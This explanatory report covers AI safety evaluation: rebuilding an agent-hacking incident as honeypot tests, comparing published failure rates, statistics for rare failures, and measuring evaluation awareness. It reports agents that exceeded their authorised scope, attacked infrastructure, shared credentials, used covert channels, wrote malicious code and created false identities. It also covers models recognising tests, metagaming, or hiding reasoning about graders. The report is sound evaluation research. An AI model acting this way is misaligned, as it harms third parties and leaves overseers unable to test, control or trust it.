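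Some of the causes lie in the model's training, and rebuilding the scenario can't reveal them. OpenAI found that one training run behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to use, and that this behaviour became more common as the run went on. Some agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar episodes. For deeper investigations, it recommends retraining with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders need the developer's help to do either.

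### Rebuilding the scenario and checking that the original model fails

The original incident began in an environment that OpenAI considered secure, so the rebuilt version must not depend on the same kind of barrier. OpenAI used a honeypot, a decoy that the agent has no permission to attack. For some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure. An agent that attacks the decoy has already exceeded its authority, so the test doesn't have to give it a route to the internet or to another company.

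One decoy was a registry of Python packages with a flaw in access-token renewal that let an ordinary user become an administrator. The decoy closely resembles an episode on 26 June, when agents used a token-renewal flaw to take control of Artifactory. It is less like the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, when hundreds of agents shared credentials and divided up the work.

OpenAI separately tested how its models respond to other agents. In that test, an agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board containing instructions, such as to disclose private information. In the first published results, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. Splitting an incident into separate tests makes each one easier to interpret, but the tests don't measure how a model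 behaves when the conditions occur together, as they did in July.

Running the original model on the rebuilt incident shows whether the rebuild has kept the conditions that matter, because the model should fail again. Sol did attack the decoys in about half of its runs, but OpenAI attributes most of the real attack to the research model. OpenAI stopped all use of that model on 25 July, moved the affected versions to restricted storage, and hasn't published a honeypot result for it. The test has therefore been confirmed only on Sol, which played the smaller part in the incident. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model should keep a secured copy for such checks.

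A few runs of a rebuilt incident may not be enough to reproduce the failure. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, 3.5% of them failed. At that rate, an evaluator who ran a perfect rebuild 20 times would see no failures about half the time, and would need about 85 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The real agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join were far from independent.

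### Several figures for one honeypot test

OpenAI has published different failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%, while the system card released the same day gives 55.4%. The system card's 22 September appendix adds results from a slightly updated version.

| Published | What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, post before launch | Attempts to access the decoys | 56% | 0% |
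| 3 September, launch page | Going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0% |
| 3 September, system card | Substantial attacks on the decoys | 55.4% | 0% |
| 22 September, updated test | Attempts to exploit the decoy | 59.6% | 0% |
| 22 September, updated test | Successful exploits | 53.0% | 0% |

Most likely, the launch page's 48.2% counts successful attacks and the card's 55.4% counts attempts, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this. The two figures differ by 7.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6-point gap between attempts and successes in the updated test. The figures could also come from different reasoning effort levels, because the launch page reports each score as the maximum at any effort. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "maximum" means the highest score or the best one when lower is better.

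Attempted attacks are a better measure of safety training than successful ones, because success also depends on skill. In the updated test, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attempted an attack in 19.7% of runs and succeeded in 9.9%. That is about half of its attempts, compared with almost nine out of ten for Sol. Counting only successes would make Luna look safer than its behaviour justifies.

### What Astra's zero shows

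The difference between Sol and Astra is large, whichever measure OpenAI used. Astra captured the legitimate flag in only 1.3% of runs and ended nearly all the others with neither flag, so Astra solving the assigned tasks and having no reason to cheat doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI presents the result as evidence that training against cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks carried over to an unfamiliar situation, since none of its training environments targeted the honeypot. It limits this conclusion because the test covered only two planted services, used unusually difficult hacking tasks, and ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have.

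Critics reply that the training after the incident covered this domain. OpenAI's publications support part of that objection. Its incident report describes "new targeted remediations for each of the misalignment behaviors" it had observed, and its post of 1 September says its alignment work focused especially on respecting security restrictions and staying within the authorised scope. A developer can train a model thoroughly on that subject without showing it a honeypot.

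The dates also show that the incident is not a temporal holdout for Astra. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the incident, so Astra was still in training when the staff knew what had happened. If the case is dated by the earliest day that OpenAI's staff could have learned of it, its date is even earlier, around 26 May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The honeypot is a new test that the developer wrote about a failure it already wanted to fix.

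On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in Astra's family found signing keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI stresses that this model had different post-training from Astra. If so, Astra's better behaviour probably comes in large part from its own post-training, the stage that OpenAI could still adjust in response to the incident.

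The gap between the two models is two- to threefold in the Codex replay and in the simulated workplace tests with the default confirmation policy, but more than fivefold in the workplace tests without that policy. Critics' claim that the gap is only two- to threefold in realistic work settings therefore doesn't hold for the tests without the policy.

The breakdown by type of harm strengthens the criticism. With the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% for Sol, and leaked data 4.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Sol. These are modest reductions in failures unrelated to hacking. Circumventing restrictions, the category closest to the incident, fell from 0.2% to zero. Sol's rate was already so low that these work tests could hardly have shown an improvement, so they neither confirm nor contradict the honeypot result.

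The remaining objection is that Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI found much more reasoning about grading and testing in the honeypot runs than in its replay of coding work. Most of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the task was intentionally impossible. OpenAI says that evaluations with such reasoning can be treated as if the model had seen them during training. By that standard, the honeypot result should count for much less. For a similar reason, Apollo Research concludes little from the low rates of misbehaviour it found.

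Recognising the test can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built and still attacked it in most runs. Astra might differ from Sol in what it does after recognising a test rather than in what it would do during real work. The published results can't show which is true.

The smaller GPT-6 Sol, released later in September, also never attacked the honeypot. But when it found the simulated message board, it followed the unauthorised instructions in 11% of runs. A zero on one test therefore doesn't show that a model will pass another test based on the same incident.

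### A different incident and the opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute built its own test from other incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. These were supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people install. The test gives the agent a difficult hacking exercise after its earlier attempts have failed, with internet access that appears to have been left on by accident. All the tool results are simulated, so the agent can't reach anything real.

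In results published with the system card, Astra acted outside the exercise's scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for outside projects and created false identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra acted outside the scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

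On 28 September, the institute reported a direct comparison in which a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off. The 29.2% and the earlier 12% probably come from different versions of the scenario or different definitions of an attack.

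Astra therefore did better than Sol on OpenAI's test and worse on the institute's. Skill could explain part of the reversal, because the institute's comparison counts completed attacks and Astra is the better hacker. It solves 42.4% of ExploitGym tasks, compared with Sol's 30.3%, and its lead is much wider on recently discovered browser flaws. Comparing attempted attacks would help settle this.

Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. A model's belief that its target is fake therefore doesn't reliably protect real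 targets.

In one respect, the institute's result deserves more weight than the honeypot result in judging the transfer claim, because a separate organisation wrote the test from different incidents. It is direct evidence against a broad claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that Astra leaves planted internal services alone. Both tests relied on an unstated limit, so whether the limit was written down can't explain the difference between the results.

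### Varying the surface and the structure

The reversal shows why an evaluator should turn one incident into several tests. The evaluator can change the names, software and subject matter while keeping the conditions that caused the failure. These changes are now necessary for the Hugging Face case, because models trained after August 2026 may have learned from the reports to be careful around anything called Artifactory or ExploitGym.

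OpenAI's report contains real events that can serve as variants. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files, but it had no internet access, so it tried to get out through Artifactory. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time on a website that offered no way to set one. It found that its browser had full administrative rights and used them to take control of the system and change the time. Both are ordinary office tasks that the agent couldn't finish as instructed, so they are closer to the office agent's work than a hacking exercise is.

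Changing the structure means changing the conditions, for example by adding a written prohibition, a colleague who can grant permission, or an easy way to report that the task is impossible. In at least one version, using the shared service should be a permitted part of the task. Otherwise an agent could pass every test by refusing to use any package server.

Suppose a developer runs an agent with and without its safety training and gets these failure rates.

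| Version | Without safety training | With safety training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking task, original names | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| Hacking task, new names | 54% | 1% | 98% |
| Spreadsheet with unreachable files | 30% | 12% | 60% |
| Same spreadsheet, with a written prohibition | 10% | 1% | 90% |

The training carries over almost completely to new names, but much less to a new kind of work. An explicit rule helps both versions of the agent, so a developer that included such a rule in every test would miss most of the remaining problem.

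The system prompt can have an even larger effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its original level when it ran with the production Codex harness and instructions. If Sol's 55.4% rate fell by the same proportion, it would be below about 0.6%. Testing without the production instructions is more useful for comparing the two models' training, but a claim about customers' agents needs a test that includes those instructions.

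All of these variants belong to one attack family, as the term is used for red-team findings. If the developer trains on the spreadsheet version, the others are no longer cleanly held out. Even a hundred variants are still evidence about only one incident.

### Searching old logs for unnoticed incidents

Developers can find more cases by searching their existing records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and at first found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. Evidence may therefore have been in the logs for months before Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. In one case, a malicious software package published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a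 fourth hacking incident in September.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate is a poor guide to how often customers' agents do such things. The runs were tests, and a break-in could happen only if a configuration mistake gave the agent access to real systems. The search may also have missed cases. If it catches 80% of them, finding three suggests there were about four. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, reviewers have to read about 141 false alarms, which is manageable for a developer with this many runs.

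An evaluator can estimate how much a search misses by hiding known incidents among the logs and counting how many the search finds. Some of these should differ from the incident that prompted the search. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs and improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour it had just seen. A search tuned this way is good at finding similar incidents, but may miss an agent that misuses its access in a very different way.

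## Counting rare failures

In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a flag at severity 4, the highest level. The true rate of such failures could still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with this result depends on the number of cases, how independent they are, and how reliably the grader recognises a failure.

### What zero failures rule out

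Suppose an agent fails in each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By this calculation, known as the rule of three, the office developer would need 300 tasks without a failure to support a ceiling of 1% on the failure rate. With only 50, the ceiling would be 6%.

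For the severity-4 flags, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 54,218, or about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 55 such flags. The behaviour itself may be more common than the flags. If the monitor recognises only half of the real cases, the bound on the real rate doubles to about 11 per 100,000. Because both models had no such flags, the result is no evidence that either is safer at this level.

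A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect.

| Failures seen in n cases | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n |

These bounds hold only if the developer fixes the number of tasks, n, in advance. If the developer keeps adding tasks until the bound drops below 1%, testing can end on a lucky stretch, and the bound will be too low more than 5% of the time.

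Calculations that need a ratio or a logarithm can also fail when the count is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K failures in N cases into the rate (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). For the severity-4 flags, this gives 0.9 per 100,000. That figure is a rough central estimate, so it would be wrong to report it as an upper limit.

Smoothing hardly changes a count of 34, but when there are no failures, the smoothed rate depends entirely on the number of cases tested. It is 50 per 100,000 after 1,000 cases and 0.05 per 100,000 after a million, so two models with no failures can seem to differ a thousandfold. Smoothing also can't supply missing information. None of the earlier GPT-5 models had failed on the Challenging Prompts for extremism. Smoothing made it possible to fit a line to those zeros and forecast GPT-5.4's rate in real use, but the forecast was 0.1 per 100,000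 and the actual rate was 4.6.

### Comparing 34 flags with 73

At severity 3 or higher, Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a ratio of 0.47. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of such a ratio is about √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.70. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but Astra's reduction could be as small as 30% or as large as 69%.

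This calculation treats the two counts as coming from separate samples, although both models faced the same tasks. If c tasks drew a flag for both models, the standard error becomes

√((34 + 73 − 2c) ÷ (34 × 73)).

With c = 0, the result is the same as before. With c = 20, the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.64. A task that both models fail doesn't help distinguish them, so removing the noise it adds makes the comparison more precise.

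Clustering usually has the opposite effect. Tasks from one employee or one code repository resemble each other, so a hundred of them contain less information than a hundred unrelated tasks. With m tasks per person, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how much more alike two tasks from the same person are than two from different people. Suppose the 54,218 tasks came from 1,000 employees, about 54 each, and ρ is only 0.02. The variance then roughly doubles, and the interval for separate samples widens to between 0.26 and 0.84.

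When two models are compared, ρ should describe the difference between them. A repository that raises both failure rates in the same proportion largely cancels out of the ratio, but one whose deployment script causes only Sol to fail changes it. An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by drawing 1,000 employees at random with replacement, taking all of each employee's tasks, and recalculating the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives an interval that accounts for both pairing and clustering. Repeating the procedure with repositories instead of employees shows which grouping matters more.

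Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. If it doubles the variance, 54,218 tasks provide only as much information as about 27,000 independent ones, and the severity-4 bound rises to 11 per 100,000. Repeated trials are an extreme case of clustering. Running 500 tasks 20 times each produces 10,000 runs and a precise failure rate for those 500 tasks, but is little help in predicting failures on new tasks from customers.

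### How common a new kind of failure must be

Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of failure not yet on their list. They calculated in advance how common a new kind of misalignment would have to be for the audit to be very likely to find it.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit finds any kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A kind with an expected count of 20 occurs fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples, compared with 46% for an expected count of ten. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, so the chance that at least one of them occurs fewer than ten times is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

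The audit found no new kind of misalignment, which supports the claim that none occurred at a rate above the threshold. But in a product that gives 100 million responses a day, a failure with a rate just below the threshold would still happen about 2,900 times a day.

The assumption of at most ten new kinds of failure makes little difference, since allowing for 100 raises the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of perfect recall matters much more. If the audit must detect ten cases but detects only 30% of occurrences, the threshold rises to 9.5 per 100,000. If a failure leaves no sign in the transcript, no number of conversations will be enough to detect it. Calculator hacking was common, so its rediscovery is weak evidence that the audit would detect a failure that occurred only ten times. Hiding known failures in the sample, as in a search of old logs, would be a better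 test.

Plain counting can't reliably detect or measure much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears in a simulation of one million is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A 95% chance would require 30 million conversations. If the failure did appear once in the first million, the developer would estimate its rate at one in a million, which is ten times too high.

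### When most of the flags are false

Suppose the office agent leaks a file in 10 of every 100,000 responses. The grader catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. In 100,000 responses, it flags 9 leaks and about 100 harmless responses. More than nine in ten flags are false, and counting every flag as a leak gives a leak rate about eleven times the real one.

In principle, the developer can correct for this. Let π be the true prevalence, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. The total share of flagged responses is

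q = sπ + f(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

With 109 flags, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.00100) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which is the correct 10 per 100,000. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. The estimate becomes 21 per 100,000 if the developer believes f is 0.09% instead of 0.10%, and negative if the developer believes it is 0.11%.

Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 responses that people had confirmed to be harmless. Even if f were known exactly, this sample could not give a reliable count of real leaks, because chance alone moves a count of 109 by about 20 in either direction, which is twice the number of real leaks.

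Having people read the flagged responses takes far less work. Reviewers who check all 109 find the 9 real leaks, and dividing by the grader's 90% recall gives an estimate of 10 leaks per 100,000 responses. This estimate no longer depends on the grader's false-positive rate, but it still depends on recall. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses won't measure recall, because only one of the almost 100,000 is a leak, but the developer can again use known failures.

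Reviewing cases can also show why a grader and a monitor disagree. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that could read only an agent's reasoning judged whether the user had confirmed an action. OpenAI read the cases the monitor had missed and found mostly flaws in the test, not hidden reasoning. In some cases, the user had approved the action in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

The same errors could change the comparison between Astra and Sol in either direction. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% of tasks for both models, about 16 flags in each count would be false. The real counts would be about 18 for Astra and 57 for Sol, and Astra's reduction would be 68% instead of 53%. But if Astra's less revealing reasoning meant that the monitor caught only 60% of its failures, compared with 80% of Sol's, the corrected counts would be about 57 and 91, a reduction of 38%. A small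 team could read all 107 flagged trajectories in a few days and establish how many flags were false. Measuring how many failures the monitor misses requires failures identified another way, such as by checking the state of the files afterwards.

### Testing risky cases more often

To estimate rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which tests a larger share of the cases where failures are likely and then corrects the estimate for that imbalance. Suppose the office developer has a million customer requests and can replay only 20,000. A quick filter picks out 10,000 requests that involve passwords, payments or other people's files. The agent would fail in 100 of these and in 20 of the other 990,000, so the true rate is 12 per 100,000.

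A random sample of 20,000 would contain two or three failures. The developer instead replays all 10,000 risky requests and 10,000 of the others. It finds about 100 failures in the first group and, most likely, none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of all requests gives

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0% = 10 per 100,000.

This is close to the true rate, and the 100 failures are enough to compare the agent with and without its safety training. But the upper bound for all requests is about 40 per 100,000, because by the rule of three the ordinary requests could have a failure rate of up to 30 per 100,000. Two failures in a plain random sample of 20,000 would have given a smaller upper bound, about 31. Stratified sampling improves the estimate if the filter is good, but it can't show that the filter is good. Each ordinary request in the test represents 99 others, so a single failure among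 the tested ordinary requests would double the estimate.

### Making failures more likely and correcting for it

The methods so far run each case once or a few times, but a model that responds safely once may respond unsafely on another attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave only its single most likely answer, which was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

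Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer x by

(probability that the original model writes x) ÷ (probability that the unsafe version writes x).

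If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all samples estimates the original model's failure probability. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

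The evidence is weaker for much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of the published estimates are far smaller than 10,000 samples can check. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and an innocuous rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling can check the second figure. The first may be right, or it may be too low because the unsafe version never produced the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give.

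A related approach changes the inputs instead of the outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) searched for inputs that make a very small model produce a chosen word, then reweighted those inputs to estimate the word's probability. They tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about 65,000 model calls per estimate, and checked the estimates against more than four billion random inputs. Reweighting gave better estimates than plain sampling. It also did better than a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations and needs no observed failures.

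But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the search often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, which makes the estimate zero. A developer who reads that zero as evidence of safety makes the same mistake as with a small test. The rule of three gives no bound here because the inputs are not a random sample.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

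In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst request is to produce a failure among many more requests than anyone has tested. They first measure each test request's probability p of producing the failure and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to these points. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst request in a larger set.

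In effect, −log p, where p is the failure probability of the worst request, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly show no failures.

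Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 requests, they forecast the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over all test sizes, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts that are too low are usually worse for safety than forecasts that are too high. Theirs were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

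Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

In the test closest to agents, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 system prompts such as instructions to act as a health or sales assistant. When no prompt in the test set had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended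 work.

Both the forecast and the test assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk of unseen requests. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each and divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Nearly every request therefore has rewordings in both sets, which makes forecasting easier, and success shows only that the forecast carries over to new wordings of the same requests.

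### Long agent runs

Neither group tested these methods on agents that act over many steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, in which the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its turns. Such products quickly become unstable. If each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, the average factor is 1. The average weight after 100 steps is therefore still 1, but a typical run has a weight of about 1/3,300. The average depends on a few runs with enormous weights, which a sample of 1,000 runs would probably miss, so the estimate would usually be far too low.

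Angell and colleagues reduce a similar problem in single answers by having an unsafe version of the model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. An evaluator could test an agent the same way, using the unsafe version for one step, such as the one after the agent finds an administrator's password, and the real agent from then on. This keeps the importance weights manageable but finds only failures that begin at the chosen step. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders testing a commercial agent rarely have.

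Extrapolating from the worst cases avoids the product of weights but needs a failure probability for each task. Running 1,000 office tasks 500 times each would take 500,000 complete agent runs, each with its own copy of the customer's mailboxes and folders. The developer can avoid many of these runs by stopping early on tasks that are clearly not among the ten worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest for chat. Errors missing from the tool simulator are a harder problem. If the agent leaks a file only after an unusual server error that the simulator never produces, the task's measured failure probability is zero however many times the developer runs it.

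## Checking how closely the test set resembles deployment

An upper bound on a failure rate applies only to the kinds of cases the developer tested. The office developer chose its 4,000 tasks at random from August and September, but suppose it could rebuild the mailboxes and folders for only 3,100 of them. If the other 900 are mostly long jobs involving many people's files, the remaining test tasks are easier than the work customers give the agent. The developer can look for such differences by comparing the test tasks with current use and by checking whether the model can tell the two apart. After release, it can compare the predicted failure rates with the real ones.

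### Comparing the tasks with current use

Usage logs record the type of work, length, tools and permissions for every task, including the 900 that the developer couldn't rebuild, so the developer can compare the mix of tasks in the test set with the mix in recent use. But the two sets can match on each feature separately and still differ in how the features combine.

Suppose that 20% of tasks are long and 20% give the agent administrator rights, both in the test set and in real use. If the two features are unrelated in the test set, 4% of its tasks have both. If administrators tend to delegate long jobs, 16% of real tasks might have both. An agent that fails in 5% of tasks with both features and 0.1% of the rest would fail in about 0.3% of test tasks but 0.9% of real ones.

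A developer can use a classifier to search for such combinations. The developer takes equal numbers of test tasks and recent real tasks, trains the classifier on half of them to predict which set each came from, and checks it on the other half. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random real task as more likely to be real than a random test task. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the sets completely.

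A high score can have a harmless cause, such as false names that a privacy filter put into the test tasks. The developer should find out which features the classifier relies on, remove the harmless ones and retrain the classifier. The remaining differences show where the test set has too few cases. If the classifier correctly gives a task a probability c of coming from real use, tasks like it are c/(1 − c) times as common in real use as in the test set. At c = 0.9 they are nine times as common, so the developer can give them nine times the weight when calculating the failure rate. When c is close to 1, the test set has almost no such tasks to reweight, so the developer needs new cases.

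A low score is only weak evidence that the test set resembles deployment. Suppose 2% of real tasks involve a new payments feature that the test set lacks, and the other 98% match the test set perfectly. Even a classifier that identifies every payment task as real has an AUC of only 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. If the agent fails in 30% of payment tasks and 0.4% of the others, its real failure rate is about 1%, two and a half times the 0.4% measured in the test.

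### Three measures of evaluation awareness

The tested model may detect differences between tests and real use that the developer's classifier misses. Williams and colleagues checked for this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Another searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how something outside the task's scenario, such as a grader or monitor, will judge or oversee the model.

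| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included alignment tests, coding tasks and mathematics questions, some of them private. The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The detector should therefore flag a realistic test set about as often as it flags real use, rather than never.

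For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. This is good evidence that replay removes most of the clues in traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations with its own users. In a forecast, a newer model continues an older model's conversations, and the style of the older model's replies could be a clue.

The three measures can disagree because classifying a transcript shows what a model can recognise when asked, while its written reasoning shows only what it mentions unprompted. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats the written reasoning as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the prompted judgement as closer to an upper bound. In one of its experiments, the simulator repeatedly revised its messages after a copy of the tested model criticised their realism. Claude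 Opus 4.7's average score for mentioning a test fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. But when it had to choose between a test transcript and a real one, it still identified the real one 89% of the time, down from 97%.

Metagaming is a broader category, because a model can think about graders without believing that it is in a test. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found it in about 0.03% of sampled responses from real ChatGPT use, after people checked the flagged responses. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, o3's metagaming rate fell from 54.9% late in its capabilities training to 2.7% at release, and its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down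 its reasoning about graders.

### Clues that come from the comparison itself

A detector can also score well because the researchers chose poorly matched sets of test and real trajectories. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, has 413 test trajectories and 333 real ones. Agentic tasks make up 24% of the tests and 44% of the real cases. A program that called every agentic trajectory real and every chat a test would be right for 460 of the 746, or 62%, without reading any of them. The benchmark's division of its data allows chats and agentic tasks to be scored separately, which removes this advantage.

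Misbehaviour can be another clue that a session is a test, because tests are designed to provoke it and most real sessions contain none. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore compares its tests with 30 real sessions, 10 of which carry misalignment labels. Each test continues a real session, so the paper also measures how often the original session passes for real when compared with the same 30. If the original passes more often than the continuation, the added part has made the session less realistic.

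This precaution would help with a result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic asked the model how likely each transcript was to be synthetic, and compared its scores for several kinds of test with those for 89 real coding sessions by Anthropic employees. Opus 4.8 easily recognised the fully simulated sessions, although Anthropic had worked harder to make them realistic than is usual for alignment tests. It had more trouble with tests that continued real sessions in a working sandbox. But almost all the text in those transcripts came from the real sessions, which may have outweighed clues in the few new turns. Anthropic also notes that a malicious model could deliberately do badly on this measurement.

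The UK AI Security Institute made a fairer comparison by using real sessions and synthetic versions of the same tasks. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could tell them apart with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. A test set that passed this check with one model may therefore fail it with the next, so the developer has to repeat the check for each release.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

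A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it and without anyone asking. To look for this, Anthropic recorded how the internal activations of an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 differed between prompts about being tested or monitored and similar prompts about something else. It then measured how strongly the same pattern appeared in other transcripts. About 30% of the simulated coding sessions based on real ones showed the pattern no more strongly than the median real session. If the pattern were equally strong in both, that share would be about 50%.

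Anthropic then suppressed these patterns while the model worked through 200 test scenarios. The model said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, also increased misbehaviour, but by less. Both kinds of suppression made the model's output worse, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from removing evaluation awareness. None of these scenarios used the working sandbox.

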